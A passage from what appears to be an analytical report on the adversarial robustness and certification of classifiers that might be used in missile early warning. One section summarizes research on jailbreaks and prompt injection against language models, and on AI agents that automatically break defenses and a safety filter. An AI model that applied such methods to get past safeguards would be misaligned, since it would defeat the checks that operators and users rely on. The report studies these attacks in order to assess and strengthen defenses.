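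Its results have held up much better than those of other defenses. Athalye and colleagues measured 47 percent accuracy under attack for the model from Madry and colleagues. By late 2020 the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests defenses with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, listed that model at 44 percent, the best model at 66 percent and an ordinary model at zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28 percent for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in more recent RobustBench results, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model first. One of the best available models therefore still gets about a quarter of these small photographs wrong when an attacker can change each pixel by about 3 percent.

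Even a RobustBench score may overstate a model's robustness. RobustBench doesn't require an adaptive attack, because nobody can standardize one. Instead, it restricts the kinds of models it accepts. In late 2020 it listed one version of the k-Winners-Take-All defense at 18.5 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had already designed an attack that reduced another version's accuracy to nearly zero, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

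Adversarial training also makes models worse on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. On average, the robust ones lost between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, depending on the images and the kind of attack. For CIFAR-10 with the 3 percent limit, the average loss was 7.6 points. If a missile-warning model lost that much accuracy on the Space Force's 6,500 potential events a month, it would make nearly 500 more mistakes. The loss on missile tracks could be quite different from the loss on photographs, but the Northrop Grumman software is attractive because it would reduce mistakes of this kind.

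The protection also carries over poorly to other kinds of change. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few, and Athalye and colleagues note that it gains only limited robustness when the size of a change is measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint, reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten leaderboard models. This appears to mean that accuracy falls by that much more when the attacker can pick whichever measure works best. Defenders have to decide in advance which kinds of change to train against, so an enemy can choose one they left out.

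### Language models as targets and as attackers

Defenses for language models have repeated the history of image defenses. Some try to stop *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Others try to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an outsider hides in text the model is processing for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve such defenses with four methods: gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants. They chose whichever method seemed most promising for each defense and didn't limit computing power. The attacks had success rates above 90 percent against most of the twelve, although the papers that introduced the defenses had mostly reported rates near zero.

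The gap came largely from the original tests, many of which used a fixed list of known attacks. Two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's real request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense on benchmarks that suited it, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

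Language models can now carry out some attacks themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether they can break image defenses without human help. It contains 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy by more than half. In the first results, from March 2025, the best single model broke 21 percent of the real defenses. By July, a group of AI agents had broken 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the exercises, according to the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

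Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defense. In the March results, the best model got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. No model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of a programming library. But when a defense hid its gradient, the agents also failed to recognize and fix the problem. The public logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and AI models have become much better at programming since then, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do.

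Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Claudini* (2026) suggests that this is no longer entirely true for language models. The researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 attack methods and had them write, test and revise new ones. The best new attack succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method, even though the agents had developed it on other models. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing techniques. Defenders can use such agents too, and probably should before they deploy a model, but an enemy can run newer agents against it once its defenses are fixed.

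### Whether the record applies to warning models

Defenses have failed mainly because researchers took a list of failed attacks as evidence that a defense would resist new ones. They made this mistake in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2025, even after others had published detailed advice on avoiding it. The mistake has nothing to do with photographs or text, which is the strongest reason to apply this record to warning models. A warning model would also stay in service for years after its designers had finished testing it, which would give an enemy time to adapt.

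Athalye and colleagues examined every defense at ICLR 2018 that met their criteria, and seven of the nine failed, although all nine had passed peer review. The two that held up had made modest claims. This survey is less open to the objection that researchers who attack defenses may pick easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen out of thirteen, but they chose their targets partly to illustrate different ideas, so that rate can't be a fair estimate for defenses in general.

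Most of the broken defenses were also academic prototypes. A defense ministry could spend far more on engineering and testing, but it is unclear how much this would help. The agents in *Claudini* also attacked a safety filter that OpenAI had released for general use, and their best method got past it on 80 percent of test requests. However, the filter's parameters are public, so the agents had full access to it.

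The most important difference is access to the model. In nearly all the image attacks, the attacker was assumed to have a copy. A foreign government without one would have to practice on a substitute, and Tramèr and colleagues say that the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) left open whether defenses that fail against an attacker with full access might hold against a weaker one. So the record doesn't show that an enemy could reliably fool a secret warning model. However, a state that has already decided to strike might lose little by trying a deception that works only some of the time, and a spy who obtained a copy of the model would remove the protection of secrecy.

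The type of data also matters. In the simple classifier described earlier, choosing the direction of each change made an attack 100 times as powerful as random noise. That factor is the square root of the number of inputs, which was 10,000 pixels. For a track with 50 features, it would be about seven. This is some reason to think that a small track classifier would be harder to fool than an image classifier, at least with small changes. A model that works directly on infrared images would not have this advantage.

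Together, these differences make it hard to predict how often attacks on a warning model would succeed, but they do little to make a developer's report of failed attacks more convincing.

### The comparison with ciphers

Codebreakers have also defeated one cipher after another, and designers learned from each failure. Some modern ciphers have withstood decades of public attack. Adversarial training shows some of the same progress. The best CIFAR-10 scores rose from under 50 percent to about 75 percent while researchers kept attacking. But several other things would have to be true for warning models to become as secure as ciphers.

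Defenders would need a way to increase the attacker's work much faster than their own. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Adversarial training gives the defender no comparable advantage, because he has to attack every training image repeatedly, while the enemy has to attack only the inputs he plans to use. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure in the cryptographic sense.

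A warning model would also need something like a cipher's key. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key, a short secret that its users can replace if someone steals it. Engineers could retrain a stolen warning model, but adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, so the new model might have many of the same weaknesses.

Ciphers also improved because many outsiders could study them and gain a reputation by breaking them. Governments use secret ciphers too, but their designers can draw on decades of public research and on in-house codebreakers. A classified warning model would need a similar group of skilled attackers with full access and a real incentive to expose its developers' mistakes.

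Finally, defenders would need a precise definition of security that covers everything the enemy might do. Cryptographers call a cipher secure if it resists every attacker with a stated amount of computing power, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of. Researchers can write a similar definition for a classifier by limiting how much an attacker can change its input. For some models they can prove that no change within the limit alters the answer, but an enemy who can alter a missile or its surroundings doesn't have to stay within that limit.

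## What a robustness certificate proves

A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. For a classifier F, an input x and a radius r, the certificate proves that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where the double bars stand for the size of the change. Researchers call this property *certified robustness*. A model's *certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

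*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why a proof is useful. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change to the image, within the permitted size, that made the network classify it as a two.

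Most certificates measure the size of a change to the input in one of two ways. The *L-infinity* size is the largest change to any single number in the input. The 3 percent limit in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier is an L-infinity limit. The *L2* size is ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the change to each number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An L2 limit allows an attacker to make a large change in one place or smaller changes in many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of scale for an L2 radius of 1, where 1 is the full range from black to white. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that radius allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand.

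For the simple image classifier described earlier, a certificate can be computed in one line of arithmetic. The image scored 0.73, which corresponds to a weighted sum of about 1, and the answer flips when the sum reaches 0. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the sum moves by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε. So no change of less than 0.01 per pixel can flip the answer. The same kind of calculation gives an L2 radius of 1. A neural network is harder to certify because it has many layers, so its response to a change isn't a simple sum.

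### Pushing ranges through the layers

Each layer of a typical network calculates weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then replaces any negative result with zero. *Interval bound propagation* starts with a range for each input number instead of a single value and works out a range for every number in every later layer. If the lowest possible score for the network's answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the input has a certificate.

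Suppose a toy network scores a track by its brightness and acceleration, and reports a missile when the score is above zero. It calculates A = brightness + acceleration and B = brightness − acceleration, replaces B with zero if it is negative, and outputs the score A − 2B. A track with brightness 0.6 and acceleration 0.5 scores 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, A lies between 0.9 and 1.3, and B lies between 0 and 0.3. The score must therefore be at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the network will report a missile whatever the attacker does within that limit.

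This bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest A, which requires a brightness of 0.5, with the highest B, which requires 0.7. The score's true minimum is 0.5. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.2, the method gives a lower bound of −0.3 and can't certify the track, even though the true minimum is 0.1 and the answer never changes. So a missing certificate doesn't mean an attack exists. In a deep network, these errors can build up until the ranges are useless.

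Gowal and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to suit the method. They added the worst-case scores to the training loss and slowly raised the permitted change from zero, and the networks adapted to keep the ranges narrow. Calculating the ranges takes about as much computing as running the network twice. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 3 percent limit was still only 32 percent. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in a thousand categories, they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and certified about 6 percent of them at a limit of one brightness level in 255.

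### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* works with a network of any design. The defender makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each, drawn for every pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies each copy, and the defender takes the most common label as the answer. A small deliberate change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the labels.

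Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for any change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

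When there are only two labels, the proof uses the network that is easiest to fool among those that fit the observed p_A. That network separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size s reduces the winning label's share of the vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone, because the real network might be this one.

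Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. They assumed the runner-up got all the remaining votes. If the value for p_A wasn't above one half, the procedure abstained.

This leaves up to a 0.1 percent chance that the procedure issues a false certificate. That is far above one in a billion, but the defender can easily reduce it, because he generates the noise and can draw as much of it as he likes. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, reducing the maximum chance of error from 0.1 percent to one in a billion only shrinks the certified radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

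Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. This covers an attacker who turns any one pixel from black to white. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 16,384 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, the certificate covers a change of only 1.16/√16,384, or about 0.009, to each pixel. That is a little over two brightness levels out of 255, and about one fifty-fifth of the random noise that the network could tolerate.

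Smoothing has two practical drawbacks for missile warning. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, although the work is easy to divide among many processors. The procedure can also abstain from giving an answer. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the vote nearly even with a change slightly smaller than R, and that the procedure will then often abstain if it uses fewer copies. Making it abstain may be enough for an attacker who only needs a delay.

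### Why smoothing gives weak cover on large images

In the example above, the L2 radius had to be divided by 128, the square root of the number of pixels, to get an L-infinity radius. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that choosing a different noise distribution can't do much to avoid this. For a wide class of distributions, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

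To cover changes of 3 percent to every pixel of the 128 by 128 image, a defender would need an L2 radius of about 4. With p_A still at 0.99, σ would have to be about 1.7. Noise with a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white would leave the network very little to recognize.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a similar limit for any noise distribution, even one the defender chooses separately for each input. Their result applies to certificates that use only the votes, so a certificate that avoids the limit would need other information about the network. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two attempts to ease the problem, one of which samples from a second noise distribution, but finds little work on it overall.

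The limits on L2 certificates are milder. The formula for R doesn't contain d, and Cohen and colleagues note that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise per pixel before its content disappears. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem that, for a fixed σ, limits the L2 radius to about 5σ at any resolution. The limit is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. This seems to make the L2 radius shrink as 1/√d, but the ball's radius grows roughly in proportion to √d, so the two effects cancel.

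A model that classifies tracks instead of images would have far fewer inputs. With 50 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 would cover a change of 0.16 to every feature. But to get that radius, the network would have to give 99 percent of the noisy copies the same label when the noise has a standard deviation (σ) of half each feature's range. That seems unlikely if it has to distinguish missiles by fine differences in speed or brightness. If σ were 0.1, the same 99 percent agreement would cover a change of about 0.03 per feature.

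### What current models achieve

Some of the best recent results come from networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. If the winning score leads by m, and that lead can't shrink by more than K for each unit of L2 distance, no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the answer. This proof needs no random sampling. The "limited-rate" rows in the table are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled such networks up to two billion parameters. The 2019 smoothing results are from Cohen and colleagues, and the 2026 ones are from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. That paper's figures for unaltered images may come from a different noise setting than its certified figures.

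| Images | Method | L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Limited-rate, 2026 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limited-rate, 2026 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, 2026 | 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Limited-rate, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Limited-rate, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
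| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2026 | 1.5 | 72.3% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2026 | 2.0 | 72.3% | 24.8% |

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the highest ImageNet scores still come from other methods, which use diffusion models to clean the noise from each copy before the network classifies it. These methods take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

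The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a radius of 0.42 spread evenly changes each number by less than 1 percent of its range. The best adversarially trained model scored 75 percent against changes of up to 3 percent per number, but without a proof. ImageNet photographs in their usual format have about 150,000 numbers. Changing each of them by one level out of 255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.5, which is more than a certificate with a radius of 1 covers.

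L-infinity certificates are also improving slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improved on the best earlier certified accuracy for standard networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks with limited rates of change still do better than standard ones at the 3 percent limit on CIFAR-10, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

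These figures are far from the failure rates that engineers demand of aircraft or nuclear weapons. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42, the proofs show only that an attacker who stays within the radius will succeed on no more than 44 percent of the test images. And although each certificate is a proof about one image, certified accuracy is an average over a sample. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points even if future photographs come from the same source. (Feng and colleagues use "certify" in a different, purely statistical sense.)

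### A stable answer can be wrong

Certificates for test images can't cover a launch that hasn't happened yet, so a warning model would have to calculate a new certificate for each track as it arrived, before anyone knew the right label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that a certificate is much less useful when the right label is unknown. The four researchers are from the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

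A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, whether or not the current label is correct. A classifier that ignored its input and gave the same label 75 percent of the time would get a certificate for every input, with a radius of 0.34 if the noise level σ is 0.5. Likewise, a warning model that always answered "no missile" would have a certificate for every track, including those of real missiles.

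An input that someone has already altered can therefore have a certificate too. In the simple image classifier, the original image has a weighted sum of 1 and an L2 radius of 1. After an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction, the sum is −1 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The altered image is just as far from the boundary on the other side, so its radius is also 1. An officer could not tell from the two certificates which image was genuine. Cullen and colleagues accept that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie near a boundary, but note that no theory guarantees this.

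The certificate for the altered image proves that the classifier would have given the original image the same label, provided the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius. In this example the change had an L2 size of 2, so the guarantee didn't apply. To know whether it applies, officers would need to know the size of the change, which they can't learn from the certificate.

A certificate for one measure of change also gives weak protection under another. An L2 certificate with radius r covers L-infinity changes only up to r/√d, as in the 128 by 128 example. Conversely, a certificate for changes of up to 3 percent to every pixel doesn't cover a 4 percent change to a single pixel. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by a large amount, so neither kind of certificate is likely to cover it. The same is true of many changes an enemy could make to the physical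 scene.

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows the certified radius around an input can skip the region where no attack can work and search just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A defense ministry would presumably do that anyway, but an enemy who had stolen the model could calculate the certificates himself.

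### When a partial guarantee is worth having

A certificate rules out some attacks, even if it leaves others open. Cullen and colleagues agree, but they expect people to treat "certified" as meaning "secure" and neglect other protections. Their paper offers no experiment to support this prediction. The long record of broken defenses is a reason to value certificates despite this concern, because a correct proof still holds when attackers develop new methods.

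The guarantee is most useful when something else forces the attacker to keep changes small. With photographs, researchers often assume that the attacker wants to avoid a person noticing them. That assumption is weaker for missile tracks, because software may process thousands of them before a person looks at any. An attacker who can rewrite a track inside the ground network can make a large change as easily as a small one. A separate program could limit these changes by comparing each track with a protected copy of the sensor data and rejecting any difference above a fixed size. If the model's certified radius is larger than that size, any change small enough to pass the check is too small to alter the model's answer.

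As with adversarial training, the guarantee has to be worth the accuracy lost on unaltered inputs. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for a radius of 0.14 and another for a radius of 1. The first labeled 57 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the second labeled 41 percent correctly.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. A warning center could send every uncertified track to an officer, along with the raw sensor data, and handle certified tracks as before. If a track model did as well as the best CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.42, up to 44 percent of tracks would lack a certificate, or as many as 2,900 of the Space Force's 6,500 potential events a month. An attacker could increase that number by creating tracks close to the model's decision boundary, which would leave officers less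 time for each one.

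## What physical deception of sensors does to those proofs

The certificates described so far cover small changes to numbers a sensor has recorded. An enemy can instead change what the sensor observes by adding a heat source, launching a decoy, dazzling the sensor with bright light or flying an unusual trajectory. The enemy has no reason to keep the resulting changes within a limit chosen by the model's designers.

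*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker receives an ordinary input and can make only changes nobody would notice. The least restricted can submit any input. Malware authors fall in between, because their program must still do its damage but doesn't have to resemble any earlier program. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable and found no convincing example.

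A state launching a nuclear attack is in much the same position as a malware author. Its missiles must reach their targets, which rules out many flight paths, but they don't have to look like missiles from past tests. A state that only wants to cause a false alarm has even more freedom, because nothing has to reach a target.

The usual measures of how much an image has changed also fit physical changes badly. Suppose an infrared image shows a missile's plume as a square of 3 by 3 pixels, each 0.3 brighter than the background on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the plume changes nine pixels, for an L2 size of √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9. Moving it three pixels to the side changes eighteen, for an L2 size of √(18 × 0.3²), or about 1.27. By this measure, the original image is closer to one with no launch than to one with the same launch shifted slightly to the side.

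### When a certificate covers a real launch

In the earlier smoothing example, a network that gave 99 percent of noisy copies the same label had a certified radius of 1.16. Suppose a warning model labels an image of empty background "no launch" with that radius. Adding the plume changes the image by 0.9, which is inside the radius, so the certificate proves that the model will still label the image "no launch" when a real plume appears. If the plume covered only one pixel, the certificate would apply however bright the plume was, because one pixel can change by at most 1.

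The noise added to produce the certificate also hides the plume. With the settings in that example, the network could label at most about 30 percent of the launch image's noisy copies as "launch", so the vote would be "no launch".

A model that labels both images correctly must have smaller certified radii. No image can lie within the certified radius of both, because the model would have to give it two different labels. The two radii can therefore add up to no more than 0.9, or 0.45 each if they are equal. Changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 grayscale image by one brightness level out of 255 has an L2 size of about 0.5, so even this small change would exceed a radius of 0.45. Better training can't raise the limit, because it depends only on the distance between two images that need different labels.

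An L-infinity certificate can allow larger changes here. The plume changes each of its pixels by 0.3, so both images could have certificates for changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. But smoothing gives only weak L-infinity certificates for large images, and an enemy could still exceed that limit with a single bright spot.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem, which they call *excessive invariance*, in which a model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. They tested a model of handwritten digits with a proof that it would label at least 87 percent of the test images as the original digit even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit to try to turn each digit into another. For 88 percent of the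 edited images, at least 70 percent of the people who judged them agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with people on only 12 percent. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to tidy training data. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an image shows an eight. This clue survives large changes to the pixels, so training for robustness favors it, although people don't recognize an eight that way. A warning model could come to rely on a similar pattern, such as most past launches having come from a few test sites. Small changes to the image wouldn't affect that clue, but an enemy could remove it by launching from somewhere else.

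Handwritten digits are much simpler than satellite images, but the researchers chose them because they were the only images for which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the work with another digit model. Adversarial training reduced the model's accuracy from 80.0 to 57.9 percent on images altered so that the true digit changed. Training on both these images and ordinary adversarial examples raised that accuracy to 71.0 percent, but accuracy under ordinary attacks was 79.0 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for adversarial training alone. So training can ease the trade-off, at least for digits.

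Altering the correct answer for an ordinary photograph usually takes a much larger change than current certificates cover. Those certificates reach an L2 size of only about 1 or 2, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used a change of size 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes of size 30, designed with the help of an adversarially trained network, led people to give a different answer from the original about 90 percent of the time. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that excessive invariance must arise when objects are small, because a small change can then hide them. A radius of 1.16, though modest for a photograph of a goldfinch, is therefore far too large for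 a plume a few pixels wide.

A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. An engineer with one labeled example of each category could then classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

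### Fooling the model and changing the facts

In the plume example, the image contains evidence of a launch and the model misses it. In other deceptions, the model may handle its data correctly and still mislead the officers. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. He could design a subtle pattern of stickers, but he could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. If he does either of those, a classifier that reports no stop sign describes the scene correctly. Similarly, a dazzled infrared sensor may record no plume for a model to find, and a decoy that burns like a missile produces a real plume.

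On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights, with no intent to deceive anyone. Russian radar operators detected it, and its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase, before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to a nuclear response.

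A perfectly robust classifier could have reported this rocket in the same way, and it would have been correct that a large rocket was in flight. If a research rocket and a missile produce the same track, any classifier that receives only the track must give them the same label. Training can correct a model that fails to use evidence in its data, but distinguishing these two launches would require other information, such as the missing notice or a few more minutes of flight.

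### Certificates for particular physical changes

Researchers have also built certificates for changes that L2 and L-infinity limits describe badly. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that each certificate covers only the transformations in its definition. Some methods apply random transformations, such as rotations, instead of adding random noise to the pixels as ordinary smoothing does. This can be much easier than covering every possible pixel change, because a single number, the angle, describes a rotation. Other methods use a generative model, a network that produces images, to represent changes too complex for a formula. Their proofs depend on whether the generative model can produce the changes an enemy would make.

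Resistance to one transformation may not extend to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a design that made image classifiers much more robust to shifts in position, but not significantly more robust to rotation or changes of scale. Every version lost accuracy steadily as the images were rotated by up to 20 degrees. The tests measured accuracy and did not produce certificates of robustness.

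*Patch certificates* come closest to covering an object added to the scene. They assume the attacker can change one small region of an image in any way. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke most existing patch defenses with simple methods, then proposed the first patch defense with a proof.

A later method, PatchCleanser, masks part of the image, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions until the mask has covered every place the patch could be. If all the answers agree, it accepts that label. If a few differ from the majority, it tests each of them by adding a second mask in every position. It accepts a minority answer that stays the same under every second mask, because the first mask probably hid the patch. The method can certify an image if the network gives the right label with every pair of masks.

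In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that PatchCleanser certified 62.1 percent of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2 percent of the pixels. Their own method certified 75.5 percent with a single round of masks and correctly labeled 84.5 percent of unaltered photographs. But their published voting rule seems to allow a wrong answer. Each patch is hidden in exactly k masked copies of the photograph, and when the copies' labels disagree, a label with exactly k votes wins. If the patch fooled all but one of the other copies, the correct label would have k + 1 votes, and the rule would choose the majority label, which would be wrong. Both certified figures also assume a single rectangular patch of known maximum size.

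Masking could make a missile warning network miss real launches, because it treats a small region that changes the answer as suspicious. A patch covering two percent of a 128 by 128 image is about 330 pixels, and the plume covers nine. Any mask that hides the plume leaves an empty scene, which the network labels "no launch". Adding a second mask doesn't change that label, so PatchCleanser would accept it and discard the correct majority prediction. PatchCleanser works for photographs because the object is usually larger than the patch.

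A model might also classify a *time series*, such as a plume's brightness from second to second. If a signal arrives slightly early or late, nearly every number in it can change, although its shape stays the same. *Dynamic time warping* allows for this by stretching or compressing two signals in time to find their best match before measuring the distance between them. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first certificate based on this measure.

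Their method starts with an ordinary L2 radius r from smoothing. For each moment, it finds the largest difference between the signal at that moment and its values at nearby moments, within a fixed window. If M is the largest of these differences and R is the square root of the sum of their squares, the new radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M when r is greater than R, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose r is 1.16 and the signal has 100 readings. If each difference is 0.1, R is 1 and the new radius is about 0.50. If each difference is 0.12, R is 1.2 and the new radius is zero. The certificate is therefore weakest when the signal changes quickly, and a launch is likely to change the brightness rapidly.

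On benchmark data, Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 18.7 percent in F1 score over older certified models under time-warping attacks. F1 combines missed events and false alarms. The guarantee covers distortions of a signal in time and limited changes in its values, but an enemy could also use a missile whose plume looks different.

### Deceiving infrared and radar together

Dual phenomenology makes some of these deceptions harder. A heat source on the ground may fool an infrared satellite without producing anything that radar would track as a missile. Suppose an enemy has a 30 percent chance of fooling each sensor's classifier, independently of the other. The enemy then has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of fooling both, which is necessary to cause a false alarm, but a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.7²) of fooling at least one, which is enough to stop the sensors from confirming a real attack.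 In Blair's timeline, the radars also have no data for roughly the first ten minutes.

The chances of deceiving each sensor may not be independent, because one object can affect both. A decoy rocket has a hot plume and reflects radar. The Norwegian rocket could have passed a check by both kinds of sensor, since both would have detected a real rocket.

A model that fuses the two kinds of data may give an attacker a single target. Suppose each sensor produces a score from 0 to 1. If both scores must exceed 0.5, an infrared score of 0.9 and a radar score of 0.2 don't confirm a launch. A fused model that averages them gets 0.55 and, with the same threshold, reports a launch, so the attacker only had to deceive the infrared sensor. Averaging can also help the defender. If the attacker suppresses the infrared score to 0.2 during a real attack, a radar score of 0.9 still produces an alert. Showing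 officers the two separate scores beside the fused one would preserve the information that Richter and Tom worry about losing.

Testing a fused model requires a threat model that describes how one physical cause affects both sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that reads two radiation monitors responding to the same particle beam. Each reading could therefore change through noise in its own monitor and through a disturbance common to both. Retraining on attacks of this kind raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6 percent without reducing accuracy on ordinary data.

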